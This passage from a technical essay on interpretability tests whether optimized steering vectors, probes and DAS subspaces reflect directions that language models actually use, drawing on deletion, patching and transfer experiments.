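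Even when control words have the same starting probability as the target, the target may be easier to produce because the model already has a related ability. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested vectors meant to make six models perform 12 tasks, such as forming the past tense. Steering worked best on tasks where the unsteered model was already accurate, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. Part of this pattern is expected, because a task that starts at 60% needs less help to reach 90%, but it also fits the paper's conclusion that such vectors redirect existing abilities. A network can have an ability without ordinarily using the direction found, so evidence of use has to come from results that the direction was not optimized to produce.

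### Does the effect carry over to new tasks and prompts?

A vector can pass a test on held-out examples even when the model had no mechanism for the task before the search. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) generated a small random network that maps four integers to four others. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could not have seen this function in training, and only 0.1% of its answers even had the right format. They then trained a steering vector at one layer to make the model imitate the random network.

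The table compares the vector with a fine-tuned copy of the model. The copy learned the function by imitating a teacher model's predictions on unrelated text. The score is R², the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the answers explain. Always answering with the average correct output would score 0.

| Test inputs | Steering vector | Fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| New integers | 0.39 | 0.38 |
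| The same integers plus 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| The same integers spelled out in English | −0.13 | 0.16 |

On new integers, the vector beat a linear fit (0.27), but it lost most of its success when the inputs changed form. That drop is hard to interpret by itself, because the teacher, which was trained directly on 50,000 examples, also fell from 0.92 to 0.49 when the numbers were spelled out.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes other optimized vectors that did work outside their training distribution. It suggests that the search found representations the model already used for other purposes, but calls this hypothesis "fuzzy".

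A subspace can also transfer only partially to new inputs. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, searched Gemma-2-2B for a subspace that represents the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Patching this subspace from one question into another should make the model choose the option in the first question's position. This always worked when both questions used lowercase labels, which had not appeared in training. Patches from questions with digit labels into questions with the original letters worked 92–96% of the time. But when the receiving question had digit labels, the success rate was only 45–49%, although the model answered 95% of such questions correctly. They conclude that the model doesn't rely on this subspace alone when the labels are digits.

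A patch should also fail where the claim predicts failure. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used a version of DAS to find subspaces for three ways of choosing a pronoun: using the one introduced with the person, the most recent one, or the stereotypical one for the person's occupation. They froze each subspace and tested it on datasets that each isolate one of the three. In Gemma-2-9B, the subspace for the most recent pronoun scored 0.99 on its own dataset and 0.12 and 0.00 on the other two. In OLMo-2-13B, the scores were 0.73, 0.75 and 0.58, so the subspace was much less specific. The other two subspaces overlapped in most models.

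Neither kind of test excludes parasite features, which can carry over to new sentences and still be selective.

### Do independently computed directions agree?

If an optimized direction nearly matches one computed without using the output, it probably isn't an artifact of the optimization. But such agreement is rare, and its absence proves little. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B questions about real and invented places, people and things. The difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of question separated them perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model invent more answers, whichever way they had hoped it would work. The cosine between this direction and one that makes the model decline to answer was −0.06.

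They also built a second detection direction by subtracting the output vectors of confident words such as "The" from those of cautious words such as "Unfortunately". Its cosine with the difference of means was only 0.11, although both directions detected invented names almost perfectly. Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.12, and ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. Galeone and colleagues interpret this consistency as a property of the models.

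The word lists offer a simpler explanation. The refusal direction was also a difference between two lists of words. Both directions promote "I" and suppress "The", while "It" appears on opposite sides. If all the word vectors were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of

(1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / √(0.4 × 0.5) = 0.11.

Real word vectors are neither, so the calculation is rough, but it shows why agreement between two directions counts as evidence only if they come from separate ingredients.

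Directions that point different ways may still act through the same later components. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared a difference of means with two trained vectors that control whether a model refuses a request. The cosines between them were only 0.10–0.42. For each vector, they identified the connections between later components that carried most of its effect. These sets of connections overlapped by about 90%, and those found for one vector also carried most of the effect of another. Random sets twice as large carried less than 10% of the effect.

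This is better evidence of a common route than the cosines are, but the route was found in the steered model, and any vector that produces a refusal might have to use it. To test whether the model ordinarily uses the same route, one could compare it with the connections that matter when the model refuses without steering.

### Does the search find the same direction again?

Runs with different random seeds may reach the same direction only because the method guarantees it. For example, a logistic-regression probe with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so every fully trained run reaches the same direction, even on shuffled labels. Repeating the search on separate halves of the data is more informative than changing the seed.

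Suppose the true class means differ by δ standard deviations, and each half contains n examples. The noise in a difference of means has squared length of about 4d_eff/n, where d_eff is the effective dimension, and the noise in the two halves is nearly perpendicular. The expected cosine between the two estimated directions is therefore about

δ² / (δ² + 4d_eff/n).

With δ = 1 and n = 500, this gives 0.56 if the effective dimension is 100, but 0.03 if it is 4,096. The two halves can therefore give almost completely different results even when the difference is real. They will also give matching results for any stable difference between the classes, including a difference in sentence length that later layers do not use.

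Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, instead computed steering vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat from seven types of prompt for each of 36 behaviours. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences within individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. This agreement therefore helps predict whether a vector will work, but a formatting quirk shared by all the pairs would also produce it.

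### What happens when the direction is removed?

If the network needs a direction, deleting it should hurt. For a unit vector w, the usual deletion is

h′ = h − (w·h)w.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang shows that the information a probe found is still in the network after the probe's direction is deleted. The network's accuracy after the deletion therefore doesn't show whether it depends on that information, though researchers often take a large fall as evidence that it does and no fall as evidence that it doesn't.

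A network might store a label y twice, as h = (y, y). If a probe reads the first coordinate, deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. The network's accuracy collapses if it reads only the first coordinate, even though y is still present. If it reads only the second, its accuracy doesn't change, even though it may depend on y completely.

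Jiang tested this in five architectures: a transformer, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2) and two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU). Each had four layers with 128 dimensions. The three tasks were to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, the combined effect of a series of swaps and rotations, and the nesting depth of brackets. Jiang trained each architecture on each task with four seeds, which gave 60 networks. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. Accuracy also recovered when Jiang deleted every direction that the first probe's weights used.

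Deleting one direction reduced the bracket transformer's accuracy by almost a third but did not reduce the new probe's accuracy. On the other two tasks, the networks' accuracy loss was at most 4.9% in the main results, but an appendix reports losses of 19% and 32% for two parity networks.

Jiang repeated the deletion to remove the information more thoroughly. Each round trained a new probe and deleted its direction, until no linear probe beat chance or 100 directions had been deleted. Jiang then deleted all these directions while the network ran. The method comes from earlier work by Elazar and colleagues, and Jiang added a comparison with random subspaces of the same rank. The table shows how much of its above-chance accuracy each network lost, with the loss for random subspaces in parentheses. The bracket column uses only the first 32 directions, because deleting 100 random directions was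 already very damaging there.

| Architecture | Odd or even | Swaps and rotations | Bracket depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 94.5% (0.1%) | 96.8% (3.9%) | 82.9% (3.8%) |
| Mamba | 46.4% (0.0%) | 97.4% (1.0%) | 56.4% (3.2%) |
| Mamba-2 | 97.2% (0.0%) | 98.1% (2.1%) | 67.2% (1.0%) |
| LSTM | 96.5% (0.0%) | 92.5% (0.0%) | 57.1% (28.1%) |
| GRU | 77.9% (2.4%) | 85.3% (2.8%) | 72.6% (14.0%) |

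Representations that had looked unimportant when Jiang deleted one direction turned out to account for most of the performance on the task. The effect was similar on the odd-or-even task in two pretrained models. Pythia-160M lost 71% and Mamba-130M lost 89%, but each lost less than 3% when Jiang deleted random subspaces. The losses varied widely between seeds, though, and the probes fell to chance within the limit of 256 directions in only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs.

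One small Mamba network performed the odd-or-even task as well after 23 deletions as before, although a new probe then scored 51.4%, close to chance. The network therefore didn't need the linearly readable information at that layer. It may have stored the answer in a non-linear form, which this method doesn't remove.

The random subspaces had the same rank as the deleted ones but probably contained less of the activations' variance. For single directions, Jiang also tested random directions with matched variance, and deleting them did almost no damage. Matching variance in the subspace comparison would make it stricter.

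Jiang found two more ways to misread a deletion. Researchers often rescale every coordinate to equal variance before training a probe. Converting the probe's direction back to the original units can turn it towards coordinates that hardly vary, and deleting such a direction changes almost nothing. In pretrained Mamba, the direction for the odd-or-even task had no more variance than a random one. Deletion also didn't have its largest effect at the layer where the probe was most accurate. On brackets, Mamba-130M's probe was most accurate at the final layer (99.0%), where deleting its direction lowered performance by 0.7 points. Deleting the probe's direction four layers earlier lowered performance by 46.3 points.

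### Can the direction predict what the network does by itself?

Prediction tests use the network's ordinary behaviour, so an intervention can't have created the effect. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used DAS to find subspaces for the variables in five tasks, then tried to predict whether the model would answer new questions correctly. The new questions differed from the original ones, for instance by giving prices in lira instead of dollars.

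One of their methods, value probing, reads the variable from the subspace and measures how clearly it takes one value or another. The other, counterfactual simulation, patches the subspace from the new question into questions the model is known to answer correctly, and checks whether the expected answer appears. Counterfactual simulation did best, improving the average AUROC on changed inputs by 13.84% over earlier methods, such as using the model's confidence or probes at places chosen without causal evidence. However, only value probing tests the subspace without intervention.

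A parasite feature can also predict the right answer well without helping to produce it, because its value on ordinary inputs still follows the component that separates those inputs. The network's mistakes provide a harder test, because a direction that only describes the input should still predict the right answer when the network gives a wrong one.

Muratore and Mathis have data on such mistakes, although from patching. They trained one subspace on Gemma's own answers to science questions and another on the correct answers. In 111 test pairs, the patch came from a question Gemma had answered wrongly. The patched model gave that wrong answer 85.9% of the time with the subspace trained on Gemma's own answers and 72.1% of the time with the one trained on correct answers. Both subspaces therefore mostly carried the model's own answer.

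A good fit also needs to be compared with a baseline. Trinley and colleagues combined their three ways of choosing a pronoun into a formula for the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula scored 0.915–0.995 in ten models, but a formula that used only the pronoun introduced with the person still scored at least 0.86 in nine of them. The probabilities also came from runs in which the researchers had patched the whole residual stream, so the result doesn't support the DAS subspaces or a claim about unpatched runs.

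### Which components write and read it?

For a network to use a direction, one component must write a value along it on ordinary inputs, and a later component must respond to that value. GPT-2's residual-stream direction for name order met both conditions. A parasite feature can appear to meet them too if the earlier components write along one part of the direction and the later ones read another. Researchers should therefore check that the later components read the same part that the earlier ones write.

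Trinley and colleagues looked for attention heads that copy the pronoun introduced with a person. They used 50 examples to find the heads and another 50 to test the effect of switching them off. In OLMo-2-1B, switching off 11 of these heads lowered accuracy from 94% to 16%, while switching off 11 random heads lowered it by 7 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off either the chosen heads or random ones lowered accuracy by 4 points, which could mean that the copying is spread across more heads. These experiments identify heads that matter for the task, but they don't show that the heads write to the subspaces found by DAS.

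Cheng and colleagues studied how a model reads the steering vectors added to it. Attention heads compute which positions to attend to and what information to copy from them, and the vectors worked mostly by changing what the heads copied. When the researchers fixed every head's attention pattern to its unsteered values, steering became only 8.83% less effective. This explains how an added vector affects the model, but it doesn't show whether the model ever produces such a vector itself.

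### Why can a located concept be hard to control?

Even a subspace that passes these tests may work poorly for controlling the model, because control can require knowing what values to insert when there is no other input to take them from. Patching only inserts values taken from other inputs.

Muratore and Mathis added a small trainable controller to their subspace for the position of the correct option. Given a requested position, the controller computes a change to the activation within the subspace. They limited the size of this change based on the size of ordinary patches. They trained the subspace and the controller together, and compared the result with controllers trained on frozen subspaces of the same rank.

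| Subspace | Requests that produced the intended answer |
|---|---|
| Trained together with the controller | 94.8% |
| Directions of greatest variance, frozen | 83.9% |
| DAS, frozen | 81.7% |
| Random, frozen | 34.2% |

DAS searched for the variable, but its subspace was no easier to control than the one containing the most variance. Ranking subspaces by how easily they can be controlled would therefore have been misleading about where the variable is located. Joint training improves control by selecting a subspace that is easy to control, so the 94.8% isn't additional evidence that the model uses that subspace. Muratore and Mathis warn that a subspace that passes the patching test need not be unique and may work through an unrelated pathway.

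The jointly trained controller can also outperform patching from real examples. For the carry in addition, it succeeded on 63.7% of requests, while patching stayed near the 50% expected by chance.

### What can optimized directions legitimately show?

An optimized direction that works on new inputs shows that an edit at that location in the network can control the behavior, within the norm and range of prompts tested. For this claim, the optimizer's freedom is an advantage, because a weaker edit might fail at the same location.

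A strong search can also estimate the most that a vector at one place in a network can do. Dubiński and colleagues trained vectors to help Qwen count letters. They compared layers, then tuned the learning rate, batch size and length of training at the best one. Accuracy rose from 27.3% to 48.8%, but the best copy of Qwen fine-tuned on a teacher's unrelated text reached 59.8%. For counts above 10, the highest number in the vector's training data, the best vector got no answers right and that copy got 11.1% right. This suggests that a single vector at that layer can't reproduce everything the copy learned. But 48.8% is only a lower bound on the best possible vector's accuracy, since a better optimizer might find one that scores higher. The researchers also chose the layer after a short training run at each one, so they may have missed a layer that needed longer training.

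When a strong search finds no direction, that is evidence that none exists, and the evidence is stronger if the search usually finds directions that do exist. A researcher can measure how often it does by planting known directions in copies of the network. Suppose the search finds 95% of the planted directions, and correctly finds nothing in 90% of the cases where there is nothing to find. A failure then multiplies the odds that a direction exists by 0.05/0.90, or about 1/18. If the search finds only half of the planted directions, the factor is 0.50/0.90, and the failure is only weak evidence. A failure is also evidence only against the kind of direction that the search could have found, so a failed search for one vector at the last token is not evidence against a change spread over several tokens.

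Many people who use steering vectors only want to change what a model does, so they don't need to know whether the model normally uses the vector's direction itself. For example, Gemma-2-2B puts unwanted formatting marks around its JSON, a common data format. Galeone and colleagues removed them from every answer in their test by adding one vector, and the answers stayed correct. A user who wants the marks removed needs to know whether the vector works on their own prompts and what else it changes. The test used 32 simple arithmetic questions, so the vector would need further testing before anyone relied on it for longer documents.

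Galeone and colleagues turned their word-based direction for detecting invented names and facts 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. With the new vector, the model declined 73% of questions about obviously invented names and 60% of those about plausible-sounding inventions. It also wrongly declined about 1 in 55 questions about real things. A user can decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile without knowing how the vector works, but should measure the rates again whenever the prompts change.
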